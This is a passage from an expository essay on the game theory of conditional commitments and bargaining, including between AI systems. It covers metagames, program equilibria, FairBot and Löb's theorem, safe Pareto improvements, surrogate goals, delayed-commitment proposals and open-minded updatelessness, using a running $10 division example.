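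The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program. A similar argument shows that no program can predict every possible opponent in the $10 game. If a predictor always finishes with an answer, an opponent could run it on the opponent's own code and then do something else, such as demanding $9 whenever the prediction is $5.

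This limits prediction, but bargainers don't need to predict every possible opponent. If opponents have to answer within a fixed time, a predictor with enough extra time can run them and see what they demand. Two programs that each start by running the other will never finish unless a time limit stops them, and each then needs a default demand. If both defaults are $9, they get nothing, even though no theorem prevented them from agreeing on $5.

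A different mathematical limit applies directly to complete policies. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* observed that nobody can be free to choose a separate response to every possible policy, because there are always more ways of responding to a set of policies than there are policies in the set. The proof goes back to Georg Cantor. Suppose a set of policies included every possible way of responding to the policies in it. One policy in the set would then respond to each policy with a different demand from the one that policy makes when it meets itself. But on meeting itself, this policy would have to make a different demand from the one it makes, which is impossible.

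So a complete policy can't come from an unrestricted menu of responses, but it might come from a restricted one. Nisan's version allows only policies whose responses depend, roughly speaking, on a finite amount of information about the opponent. Nisan expects the levels to then converge on policies of infinite order, which can respond to each other, but hasn't worked out the details. If this works, the regress would end in the mathematical sense, but two infinite-order players would still need some way to choose between $5 each and $9 for one of them.

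### Punishing a standard of fairness

Martín Soto raised the regress against Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. Like DiGiovanni, Soto objected that the other player may not choose a best response to someone who follows this rule. He can instead go one level higher, by checking what she considers fair and punishing her according to how far it is from what he considers fair. If she then chooses her best response to him, she adopts his standard of fairness.

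Suppose she thinks he deserves $5 and he thinks he deserves $7. When he demands $7, she accepts with probability just under 5/7, so he averages just under $5. But he can apply the same rule to her. He thinks she deserves $3, so when she demands $5, he accepts with probability just under 3/5, and she averages just under $3. Each has a reason to adopt the other's standard, since she would then get $3 for certain and he would get $5, but the rule gives neither a reason to switch first.

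Yudkowsky replied that he expected very intelligent agents to bargain in a way that gives neither a reason to become more sophisticated than the other. He didn't expect them to play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the one with the higher level gets $9. Against an opponent who did play that way, an agent could refuse every offer below $9, so the opponent's choice of level would make no difference.

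Soto granted that such agents could bargain this way, but asked why most of them would. An agent that develops early might believe that most others are simulating it and will adjust to whatever it does, which would give it good reason to be stubborn. Soto also pointed out that refusing is bad for both sides, since the stubborn opponent loses his $9 and the agent who refuses him loses the $1 she could have had.

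Yudkowsky's reply is partly convincing. If her chance of accepting depends only on how much he demands, he can't do better by out-thinking her, and she doesn't need to out-think him. But an opponent with the opposite standard of fairness can also ignore her sophistication. If each is certain they deserve $7 and both follow the acceptance rule, they still lose 57% of the money on average. To avoid this, they need to share the principle that sophistication earns nothing and have similar ideas about who deserves what. Soto's most important observation is that this principle is itself a higher-level standard of fairness, which agents who start with different beliefs may not share.

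Two sides can most easily share a standard when they are in the same position. Any argument for Ann to take $9 is also an argument for Bill to take $9, so an equal split is the obvious result. In 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that symmetry was the only general way he knew to end a regress in which each side's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own. Symmetry doesn't help two parties whose possible gains differ, like the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example that disagreed about the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Another critic added that even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could insist on an outcome only slightly better for the other agent than mutual defection, as in Nisan's example.

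Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less confident than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory. He thought it plausible that everyone would try to win the race by making the best commitments they could as fast as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and did not know how to derive a solution from first principles.

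## Commitments that depend on each other's commitments

Suppose Ann commits to making the same choice as Bill, while Bill commits to making the opposite choice from Ann. They can't both keep their commitments. If each instead commits to copying the other, they can both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses these examples to show why it is hard to say what strategies are open to people who can see each other's intentions.

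Randomising removes the contradiction. *Confusions re* considers players who can read each other's plans but not the random draws that carry them out. If Ann commits to cooperating with the same probability as Bill, and he commits to cooperating with one minus her probability, both commitments hold when each probability is 50%. Fixed-point theorems guarantee at least one such solution if each player's probability changes continuously with the other's. There may be more than one solution, as when Ann and Bill each copy the other's probability and any shared probability from 0 to 100% works.

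So conditional commitments must be restricted in some way to ensure that every pair of them has exactly one result. Game theorists and computer scientists have found several restrictions that guarantee this.

### Metagames

Nigel Howard was probably the first to study strategies of this kind systematically. His 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality* expands one player's options at a time, whereas both players' policies move up a level together in the hierarchy described earlier. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this, with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

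1. In the base game, Ann and Bill each cooperate or defect. The only equilibrium is for both to defect.
2. Now let Bill choose a strategy that depends on Ann's choice. He has four: always cooperate, always defect, copy her, or do the opposite. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If Bill copied her, Ann would cooperate, but he would then do better by always defecting.
3. Next, let Ann choose a strategy that depends on which of the four Bill has chosen. She has 2⁴, or 16, strategies.

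Cooperation is now an equilibrium. Bill copies Ann. She cooperates if his strategy is to copy her and defects otherwise, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If Ann defected against a copier, she would get 1. If Bill switched to always defecting, she would defect too and he would get 1. If he switched to either of his other strategies, she would defect, he would cooperate, and he would get nothing.

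Ann's strategy depends on Bill's whole strategy, but his depends only on her final action, so the dependence isn't circular. We can work out her choice first and then his.

Bell (1972), in *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games*, works through the full table and finds three equilibria, two with mutual cooperation and the original one with mutual defection. He also reports Howard's proof that further expansions add no new equilibria once each player has had a turn, so two expansions are enough for two players, even though there are infinitely many higher metagames. Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, describes another test by Howard that uses only the original game. Roughly, an outcome can be stable for a player unless she has some choice that guarantees her something better whatever the others do.

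The same construction gives a less welcome result when Ann and Bill each demand a whole number of dollars from $1 to $9 out of $10. Neither can guarantee more than $1, since the other might demand $9. So after two expansions, any pair of demands that adds up to $10 or less is an equilibrium outcome. There are 45 such pairs, compared with nine in the original game, and the other 36 leave some of the money unclaimed. For example, Ann can get $3 and Bill $4, leaving $3 unclaimed. Bill demands $4 if Ann demands $3, and $9 otherwise. Ann demands $3 against this strategy and $9 against any other. Neither can gain by switching strategies.

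### What a metagame leaves open

Players who accept all this still have to decide how many expansions to use and who will take which part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises both questions, and also asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a conditional intention when ignoring it would leave that player better off.

Bell concludes that anyone would rather be Ann than Bill, although the original game treated the two players alike. If Ann follows her strategy and Bill chooses the wrong one, he can end up with nothing while she gets 3. If Bill copies and Ann chooses wrongly, at worst both get 1. Bell's example comes from Howard's own analysis of the Vietnam War, in which one side has to adopt a policy of tit for tat and the other has to refrain from escalating against that policy and no other. Howard didn't say which side should do which, and Bell suspects that negotiators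 might see this as the central problem.

The psychologist Richard Harris objected that the new strategies are not in the original game. Bell illustrates this with a district attorney who asks a prisoner whether he confesses. The prisoner says that he does, unless the other prisoner says he will confess if and only if the first one does. The attorney may well refuse to accept this answer. Anatol Rapoport replied that some referee always has to work out what the players' strategies imply. Bell sided with Harris, and I think that is right when the players cannot make such a reply binding.

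Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma returns because a player who persuades the other to cooperate, by metagames or any other means, does better by defecting. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, described his solution as descriptive, not normative, meaning that it identifies cooperation as a possible stable outcome but does not prescribe it.

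Robinson's objection works only against players who can still change their minds, because players who have bound themselves can no longer defect. But binding doesn't determine which part they should play, or which of the 45 outcomes they should aim for.

### Committing in a fixed order

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) avoids circular commitments by having the players commit one after another. In the basic model, each player can make her action depend on the actions of those who commit after her, but not on what earlier players have committed to. The last player to commit chooses an action, and the others' actions follow from it.

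They call a set of commitments an extortion if each player's commitment is the best available given the earlier ones. (The word is broader here than in Armstrong's definition, and covers deals that benefit everyone.) Such a commitment consists of one promise, which says what the player will do if the others act as she wants, and a threat for every other case. With two players, the one who commits first can find it as follows:

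1. Pick the outcome that he likes best.
2. For each other action the second player might take, plan the response that hurts her most.
3. If none of those actions would then get her more than the chosen outcome does, commit to this plan.
4. If one of them would, move on to his next favourite outcome and try again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bill would most like to defect while Ann cooperates. That would leave her with 0, and she could get 1 by defecting, so no threat can make her cooperate. His second choice is mutual cooperation. He promises to cooperate if she does and threatens to defect if she doesn't. Ann then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates.

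When they divide $10, Bill's first attempt succeeds. He threatens to demand $9 whatever she does, which leaves her a choice between $1 and nothing. The procedure that produces cooperation in the first game produces the most lopsided division in this one, because only here does Bill have a threat strong enough to get everything he wants.

Harrenstein and colleagues prove that with two players and conditional commitments, committing first never hurts. This holds even in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who committed to a single move would lose. With three players, committing first can hurt. In one of their examples, two of the players are allies with identical interests. If a particular ally commits first, the third player can still force her favourite outcome, and the allies get 1 each. If he commits last and the other ally commits first, the allies get 2 each.

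Players can also make commitments about commitments, responding to what later players commit to do as well as to how they act. In another three-player example, one player wants to induce a second to make a certain choice, but the third can deter the second with a threat. The first player can overcome this by committing to punish the third for making the threat. With only two players, being able to make commitments about commitments makes no difference.

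The order of commitment ends the regress, but Harrenstein and colleagues take that order as given. In a commitment race, bargainers dispute the order because whoever commits first gets $9.

### Programs that read each other

Two players can commit at the same moment if each hands in a computer program that receives the other's program as data. J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard) developed this idea in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) from the game theorist Ken Binmore's proposal to study players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

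If two programs each run the other to predict its move before choosing the best response, neither finishes, because each is waiting for the other. J. V. Howard's alternative, which he called MIRROR, compares the two programs' texts instead. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

A program can check whether another program has the same text as its own without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version of fewer than 40 lines. Just before publication, he learned that R. P. McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished article of 1984.

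Suppose ten programs all play each other once, and five are copies of MIRROR while the other five always defect. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A copy of MIRROR gets 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each defector, for a total of 13.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made this into a general theory. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. He showed that a player can get any achievable payoff in such an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the others couldn't prevent her from getting. Each program does its part of the agreed plan if the texts match, and punishes any program whose text is different. As Harrenstein and colleagues explain, Tennenholtz relied on matching texts because no general procedure can decide whether two differently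 written programs always behave the same way.

Checking whether two programs have the same text can fail over differences that don't matter. J. V. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to a line of MIRROR would produce a program that recognises itself but defects against the original. The population would then divide into types that cooperate only with their own kind. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that deals with the game at hand, which helps when the rest of the code differs but not when two people have written that part separately.

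The philosopher Peter Danielson tried to build programs that would do well against many different opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two that succeeded. One approximates Gauthier's policy of cooperating with anyone who would cooperate in return. The other cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate in return and would defect if the program didn't cooperate. They do equally well against themselves, each other and programs that always defect. Against a program that always cooperates, the first gets a payoff of 2, while the second defects and gets 3, so making commitments mutual doesn't prevent exploitation. Both programs can fail to reach a decision against certain opponents.

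### A menu of commitments

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, replaces computer programs with commitment devices. Each player chooses one from a menu. The rules specify in advance what each device will do against each device on the other player's menu, so every pair of choices has a definite result.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is enough to offer each player a device called K and the option of not committing. K cooperates if the other player has also chosen K, and defects otherwise. If both choose K, they get 2 each. If one player chooses K and the other refuses to commit, K defects and the player who refused gets at most 1. The description of K mentions K, but this is harmless because K is just the name of one of the options, so a reader can tell what K does without first working out what the other player's K would do.

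The menu also avoids the limit that Cantor's argument places on complete policies, because it doesn't have to contain every possible response. Kalai and colleagues showed that for any two-player game, a single menu of fairly simple devices is enough to produce every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what she could secure for herself. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

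The payoffs include averages over different outcomes. Ann and Bill could agree to a lottery that gives one of them $9 and the other $1, with each equally likely to win, for an average of $5 each. Each device supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the winner, so neither player can bias the draw alone.

Their commitments are voluntary, since each player can always play the original game without any device. A player therefore never has to accept a deal worse than she could guarantee herself without one. In the $10 game that guarantee is only $1, so the equilibrium can still be lopsided.

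### Cooperating by proof

Programs can do better by reasoning about each other than by comparing texts. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied in 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, because a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out mutual defection. Without the theorem, both outcomes seem consistent, as they do for two people who copy each other. The FairBots would both cooperate if each could prove that the other cooperates, and both defect if neither could.

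Löb's theorem applies to formal systems strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can already prove, not for every statement, as one might expect.

Suppose Ann and Bill both submit FairBot, written in different ways if they like. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.

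1. Suppose P is provable. Then it is provable that Ann's program cooperates, and also that Bill's does.
2. Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Bill's does. So it cooperates. Bill's program cooperates for the same reason.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can follow this argument itself, because it needs only the text of the two programs and basic facts about proofs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
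5. Both programs find a proof, and both cooperate.

Each program searches through possible proofs and never runs the other program. Whether a given text is a valid proof has a definite answer that doesn't depend on how the search turns out, so the definition isn't circular, even though each program's choice depends on a fact about the other's. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and later work extended the result to searches with a large enough limit.

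If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets 0. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also described a more cautious program, much like the second of Danielson's, that defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and itself.

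The proof method improves on text matching because a few extra spaces in a program no longer matter. But it requires the programs to be open to inspection and simple enough to reason about, and few human bargainers meet either condition.

### Simulating with a way to stop

Simulation can also work if a program doesn't simulate every time. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

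When two of these programs meet, Ann's may run Bill's, which may run Ann's, and so on. But each time a program is run, it has a chance ε of cooperating without running anything, so the chain eventually ends. With ε at 5%, the chain averages 19 simulations and reaches 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one running it copies this, and so on back to the first. Both programs therefore cooperate every time.

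A program that always defects would get 3 from such an opponent 5% of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.10. It would get 2 by cooperating, so defecting leaves it worse off. The same is true for any ε below one half. The simulating program occasionally loses to defectors, averaging 0.95 against them when it could have had 1.

The outcome depends entirely on what the program does when it doesn't simulate. If it defected outright 5% of the time, two copies would always defect. In a division of $10, somebody has to choose what the program demands when it doesn't simulate, and that choice is as open to dispute as the original demand.

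J. V. Howard had considered another way to stop the regress, by giving some programs more computing time than others. A fast program can finish running a slow one and then copy the move it predicts. Slow programs that recognise a fast one do best by cooperating with it. In a population with several kinds of slow program that cooperate only with their own kind, the fast ones earn the most, because every program cooperates with them. So predicting an opponent needn't be a handicap, provided the predicting program doesn't then play its best response to the prediction. But faster programs are always possible, and Howard noted that no program ranks above all the others.

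### Dividing $10 with programs

Suppose Ann and Bill submit programs that read each other and then each demand some amount from $0 to $10. If the demands add up to more than $10, they get nothing. Take some split s, such as $6 for Ann and $4 for Bill. Each submits this program:

*If the other program is the same as this one and contains the same split, demand my share. Otherwise, demand $10.*

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose Bill has submitted it.

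1. If Ann submits the matching program, both demand their shares, and she gets $6.
2. If she submits anything else, Bill's program demands $10. She gets nothing, whatever she demands.
3. She prefers $6 to nothing, so she has no reason to change. Bill would lose his $4 in the same way.

The whole program has to match, because if Bill's program only looked for the number 6 somewhere in Ann's, she could include a 6 and still demand more.

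The same argument works for every split that gives both players something. There are nine such splits in whole dollars and 999 in cents. The argument also works if the program gives each player $3 and wastes the other $4.

The regress ends here. Ann might write a program that ignores Bill's commitment, one that punishes him for ignoring hers, or one that would have beaten him at any level of the hierarchy. None of these programs match, so Bill's program demands $10 in every case. Once either of them has submitted such a program, the other gains nothing by writing a more sophisticated one.

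But the players still have to bargain over which split to name, as a commenter observed in the 2013 discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal about fairness. Ann wants the programs to contain the split that gives her $9, and Bill wants the one that gives him $9. Each program also makes a threat under the working definition, since it will wreck the deal unless the other side names the same split. An agent that refused to respond to this threat would get nothing.

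Disagreement costs the players even more with programs than with plain demands. Of the 81 possible pairs of whole-dollar demands, 45 are compatible, but only nine of the 81 possible pairs of splits match. Suppose Ann names a split that gives her $4, and Bill names one that gives him $5. If these were plain demands, both players would get what they asked for, with $1 left over. With programs, both get nothing unless the programs contain some fallback.

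A version that uses proofs can reach agreement with more programs. Ann's program could demand $5 if it can prove that Bill's will demand $5 or less, and demand $10 otherwise. Two such programs split the money equally, by the argument from Löb's theorem. Ann's would also reach agreement with a program that always demands $4 or one that always demands $5, both of which the text-matching version would have rejected. It would still clash with a program that lowers its demand to $6 only when it can prove that hers will take $4.

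### Agents that learn to commit together

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that earlier schemes for conditional commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or their source code. They designed a simpler procedure and trained computer agents to use it. Each round has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
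2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all of them commit, each has to do what it proposed. If even one refuses, they all choose freely.

Each agent answers yes or no to a list of actions, so the commitments can't become circular. Each commitment binds only if all of them do, so no agent can be the only one bound to cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the one both players prefer. With the payoffs used above, two agents that propose to cooperate and commit get 2 each. If either proposes to defect or refuses to commit, both play the ordinary game, where they defect and get 1 each.

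The agents learned by trial and error, each trying to increase its own long-run reward. When an agent adjusted its proposals, it considered how they would affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version, each agent had access to the others' decision rules during training, and in another it had to estimate them. The experiments covered simple games given by payoff tables, games that unfold over several steps, and repeated games. Zhu and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and earned more than agents that learned independently, agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards, and agents that had a mediator. They also added a training constraint that steers agents towards equilibria with higher total rewards, so self-interest alone doesn't account for the results.

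These results support the idea that agents can learn to use mutual commitments without anyone writing the conditions for them. They are much weaker evidence about bargaining between agents that commit against each other. The procedure gives every agent the same device at the same moment, and no agent can use it to bind itself alone, so there is no room for a threat or a race to commit first. If Ann and Bill each proposed to take $7 of the $10, one of them would refuse to commit, and they would be back in the ordinary game with its nine possible splits. But an agent that could bind itself before the first stage might commit to refusing every plan that gave it less than $9, leaving the other agent to choose between $1 and nothing.

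## Limiting the loss when commitments clash

Suppose Ann and Bill have each bound themselves to take $6 of the $10. Fairness rules and matching programs are meant to prevent such clashes. Other proposals leave the dispute over shares unsettled and are meant to reduce the loss when a clash happens anyway.

For example, Ann and Bill could sign an agreement before either settles on a demand. Under the agreement, if their demands turn out to be incompatible, each will get $2 instead of nothing, and nobody will get the other $6. Each still demands exactly what he or she would have demanded without it.

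If both demand $6, the agreement leaves each player $2 better off, and if their demands are compatible, it changes nothing. Economists call a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. This one is a *safe* Pareto improvement because, however the players would have played without the agreement, it leaves neither of them worse off.

Ann and Bill can therefore sign without agreeing about what is fair or how likely a clash is. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) notes that each player in Chicken might expect the other to swerve. Both would then turn down a coin toss to decide who swerves, since each expects to do better without it. Making a crash less harmful, by contrast, leaves neither of them worse off, even if each is sure of winning.

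### Bargaining as if war were still possible

The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. Each commission can demand the desert or yield it, and can send an army or only the country's leader.

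| | Both demand | One demands, the other yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both send armies** | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| **Both send only leaders** | 1 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |

Neither country wants to disarm alone, because an armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5 and leaves the other with −5. So by default, both raise armies and risk a war.

The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send only leaders and to treat two competing demands as if they were worth −3 to each country. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the same one, as with the matching programs in a program equilibrium. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the options renamed. If they choose as they would have before, they make competing demands exactly when they would have gone to war, but each country gets 1 instead of −3.

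This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and the scale of payoffs. The parliaments don't need to know how often war would have happened. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

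### When a softer fallback raises demands

The commissions have to bargain as if a clash still meant war. The $10 game shows what can go wrong if people take the softer fallback into account.

The table uses the earlier version in which each side either insists on $6 or stays flexible, and both get nothing if both insist. It shows the outcomes in the equilibrium where both randomise, and the outcomes when a clash pays $2 each instead.

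| | Each insists | They clash | Each averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fallback** | 20% of the time | 4% of the time | $4.80 |
| **$2 fallback, demands unchanged** | 20% | 4% | $4.88 |
| **$2 fallback, demands adjusted** | 33% | 11% | $4.67 |

The fallback makes insisting less risky, so both sides insist more often and end up worse off than if they had never agreed to it. A more generous fallback increases the loss. If a clash paid each side $3, they would clash a quarter of the time and average $4.50 each. Insurers have the same problem when customers take more risks once they are covered.

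In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of keeping demands unchanged. *Participation independence* means Ann demands what she would have demanded if Bill hadn't signed. *Foreknowledge independence* means she demands what she would have demanded if she had known from the start that he wouldn't sign.

Suppose Ann expects nearly everyone to sign, so she demands $6 instead of $5 from everybody. She meets the first condition, because Bill's signature makes no difference to her demand. But she fails the second. If she meets someone who hasn't signed, she is more likely to end up with nothing than if nobody had thought of the agreement. DiGiovanni thinks it is still an open question whether safe Pareto improvements require the stricter condition.

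One way to hold demands steady is to bargain through agents who are paid as if a clash were worth nothing, while the people they represent collect the $2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead propose improving the payoffs together. In their version of Chicken, the players write their moves on paper and commit to turning each result into real actions and payments. A payoff of v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so a crash gives each player -2 instead of -9, and a player who swerves while the other goes straight gets 3 instead of 1. The winner still gets 5. Going straight is exactly as tempting as before because all the differences between payoffs shrink in the same proportion.

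That method doesn't work in the $10 game, because every successful deal already uses the whole $10, so the deals can't be improved along with the clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest bringing in an outside investor. Ann and Bill might agree that if their demands clash, the $10 will go to the investor instead of going to waste. At a clash rate of 4%, the investor would receive $0.40 on average, and so could pay each of them $0.20 in advance. Ann and Bill would still get nothing more if they clashed, so they have no new reason to insist, and each averages $5. But the investor has to trust that they haven't already settled in private.

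### Threats against something worthless

A similar device applies to threats. Suppose an extortionist says he will burn down a woman's shop unless she pays. She puts a manager in charge who would hate to see a certain painted stone smashed as much as he would hate to lose the shop, and who is just as likely to pay to prevent it. If smashing the stone is slightly easier than arson, the extortionist threatens to do that instead. He gets paid as often as before, but when the manager refuses, the woman loses a stone instead of her shop.

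DiGiovanni calls the manager's attachment to the stone a *surrogate goal*. It reduces the damage when the extortionist isn't paid but, unlike ignoring threats, doesn't change his chance of being paid. The attachment also has to be the right strength. If the manager cares too little about the stone, the extortionist goes back to threatening the shop. If the manager pays more readily to save the stone than the shop, extortion becomes more profitable.

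### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that the parliaments couldn't put probabilities on what their commissions would do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether players who do have such beliefs, possibly mistaken ones, would also choose a safe Pareto improvement. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default and works as follows:

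1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that result is wasteful, each program proposes an improvement that leaves neither player worse off.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

If Ann's and Bill's defaults both demand $6, their programs might both propose that each person get $2. But Ann's program might propose $3 for her and $1 for Bill, while Bill's proposes the reverse. Ann and Bill would then get nothing, having repeated the original dispute over a smaller sum. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

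DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap where no player could do better without another doing worse. Each player's set can depend on the other's program, so a player can offer a modest compromise to an opponent who would otherwise clash with her, without offering it to one who would have given her something better.

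Under certain assumptions, these programs guarantee each player at least the *Pareto meet minimum*, which is the least that player could get in any outcome where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. In one example, two AI assistants must schedule a meeting between two people. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. The programs guarantee each person at least 1, so the two people always meet.

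The guarantee is only $1 each when Ann and Bill can demand from $1 to $9, so their $2 fallback exceeds it. If either could demand the whole $10, the guarantee would be zero and wouldn't help them. The guarantee is much more valuable when a clash does active harm. If incompatible demands cost each of them $100, a guarantee of $1 would leave each of them $101 better off.

This minimum is chosen because it gives an opponent little reason to hold out. If Bill gets no more from a failed negotiation than he would have got by surrendering completely, Ann's fallback offer hasn't rewarded him for refusing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the minimum can't be raised in general, since players may reasonably decline to offer anything better.

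The assumptions are demanding. The players must know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and be able to read each other's programs exactly. They must also be certain that opponents won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. An opponent who refuses to renegotiate must treat Ann's program just as he would have treated its default, and one who does renegotiate must not withdraw his other offers because she has added the minimal fallback to hers. A player whose expected payoff is the same either way must prefer to renegotiate.

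DiGiovanni has since raised doubts about some of this. An opponent might use a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who renegotiates, because looking at Ann's program in detail could expose him to exploitation. The 2024 program also offers its fallback to any opponent who uses the same general kind of program, however aggressive he is, so he has little to lose by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only if he doesn't bargain harder seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

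### A delay before commitments bind

A waiting period would have helped Schelling's buyer and seller, whose binding letters crossed in the post. An online proposal called Boomerang would build one into a shared system for making commitments, such as a public computer network or an international body. Suppose the delay is one minute:

1. One second after bargaining opens, Ann publishes a commitment to take $6. It doesn't bind until 1:01.
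2. A second later, before he has seen hers, Bill publishes a commitment to take $6. His binds at 1:02.
3. Before these deadlines, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Bill's deadline is later, so the rules let him make his decision depend on Ann's. He writes, "If Ann keeps hers, I withdraw mine." She can't refer to his decision, and writes, "I keep mine."
4. After the deadlines, they open the decisions. Ann's commitment binds and Bill's lapses, so she takes $6 and he can take $4.

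The decisions have to stay sealed, or Ann and Bill would race to prove that they wouldn't withdraw. The rules therefore let anyone who learns of a decision early cancel the commitment. Bill could still write, "I keep mine," and hope that Ann has chosen to withdraw. But doing so is less tempting because both know that he was second and could have backed out safely.

The first commitments may be crude, so a further rule lets the players reach a better deal. In the proposal's example, two drivers are playing Chicken, and the second will lose 20 by swerving into a shrubbery. He offers to have both cars stop, to declare publicly that the first driver is braver, and to pay her 1. He then loses only 1, and she gets 11 instead of 10. The rule allows this deal by letting her withdraw her commitment on the condition that he keeps his new one, even though his takes effect later.

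Boomerang still leaves a race to publish first, and publishing first is worth $2 to Ann in the $10 game. The proposal accepts this initial race and tries to prevent later ones, but they keep appearing. Submitting a sealed decision very early suggests that the sender means to keep the commitment, so the rules also need to set an earliest submission time. If Ann can keep rejecting Bill's offers until the deadline, the two are back in something like an ultimatum game.

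People could also avoid the delay by committing somewhere else, or by publicly telling a reliable third party which decision to seal for them. Boomerang therefore needs nearly everyone to use the same system and to penalise commitments made outside it. Anyone who can already commit faster than others would have a reason to oppose Boomerang.

### Leaving room to learn

A minute may be enough to notice that two demands add up to $12, but not to discover a new way of thinking about fairness. This is a particular problem for updateless agents, which keep to the policy that looked best at the start. Martín Soto objects that an agent's starting beliefs can only cover so much, and that in a complicated world they will fall far short of what it would need to know to commit to anything forever.

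Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to deal with this. When an agent thinks of a possibility it hadn't considered, it adds the possibility to its starting beliefs and asks which policy would have been best given those beliefs. It doesn't revise its policy just because it has learned which of the possibilities it had already considered is true.

Kokotajlo's two AI systems committed to different formulas for a fair division. If one was open-minded and had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, then on learning about it, that system could ask what it would have committed to had it known that reasonable opponents might use that formula. It might then choose a milder response than war. An ordinary updateless system that had already considered the formula and committed to fighting anyway could not reconsider in this way.

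An opponent could try to exploit this by inventing commitments that nobody had thought of. How well that works depends on the probability the agent thinks she would have given the new possibility beforehand. Suppose a responder has never imagined a proposer who demands $9 whatever she does. Refusing his $1 is still the better policy unless such proposers make up at least 80% of those she might meet, so hearing about them gives her little reason to give in. When she could lose 100 by refusing a threat, though, the threshold was only 18%, so a frightening new possibility might well change her policy. She also has to decide whether she has learned of a new possibility or only received news about an old one, and an opponent will argue for whichever answer suits him.

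Kokotajlo has suggested postponing some kinds of thinking instead. An AI system could keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile opponents might commit to until it has found a good bargaining policy. It would then know more when it committed, without letting opponents exploit what it had worked out about them. People designing AI systems could similarly leave the choice of a bargaining policy to more capable successors.

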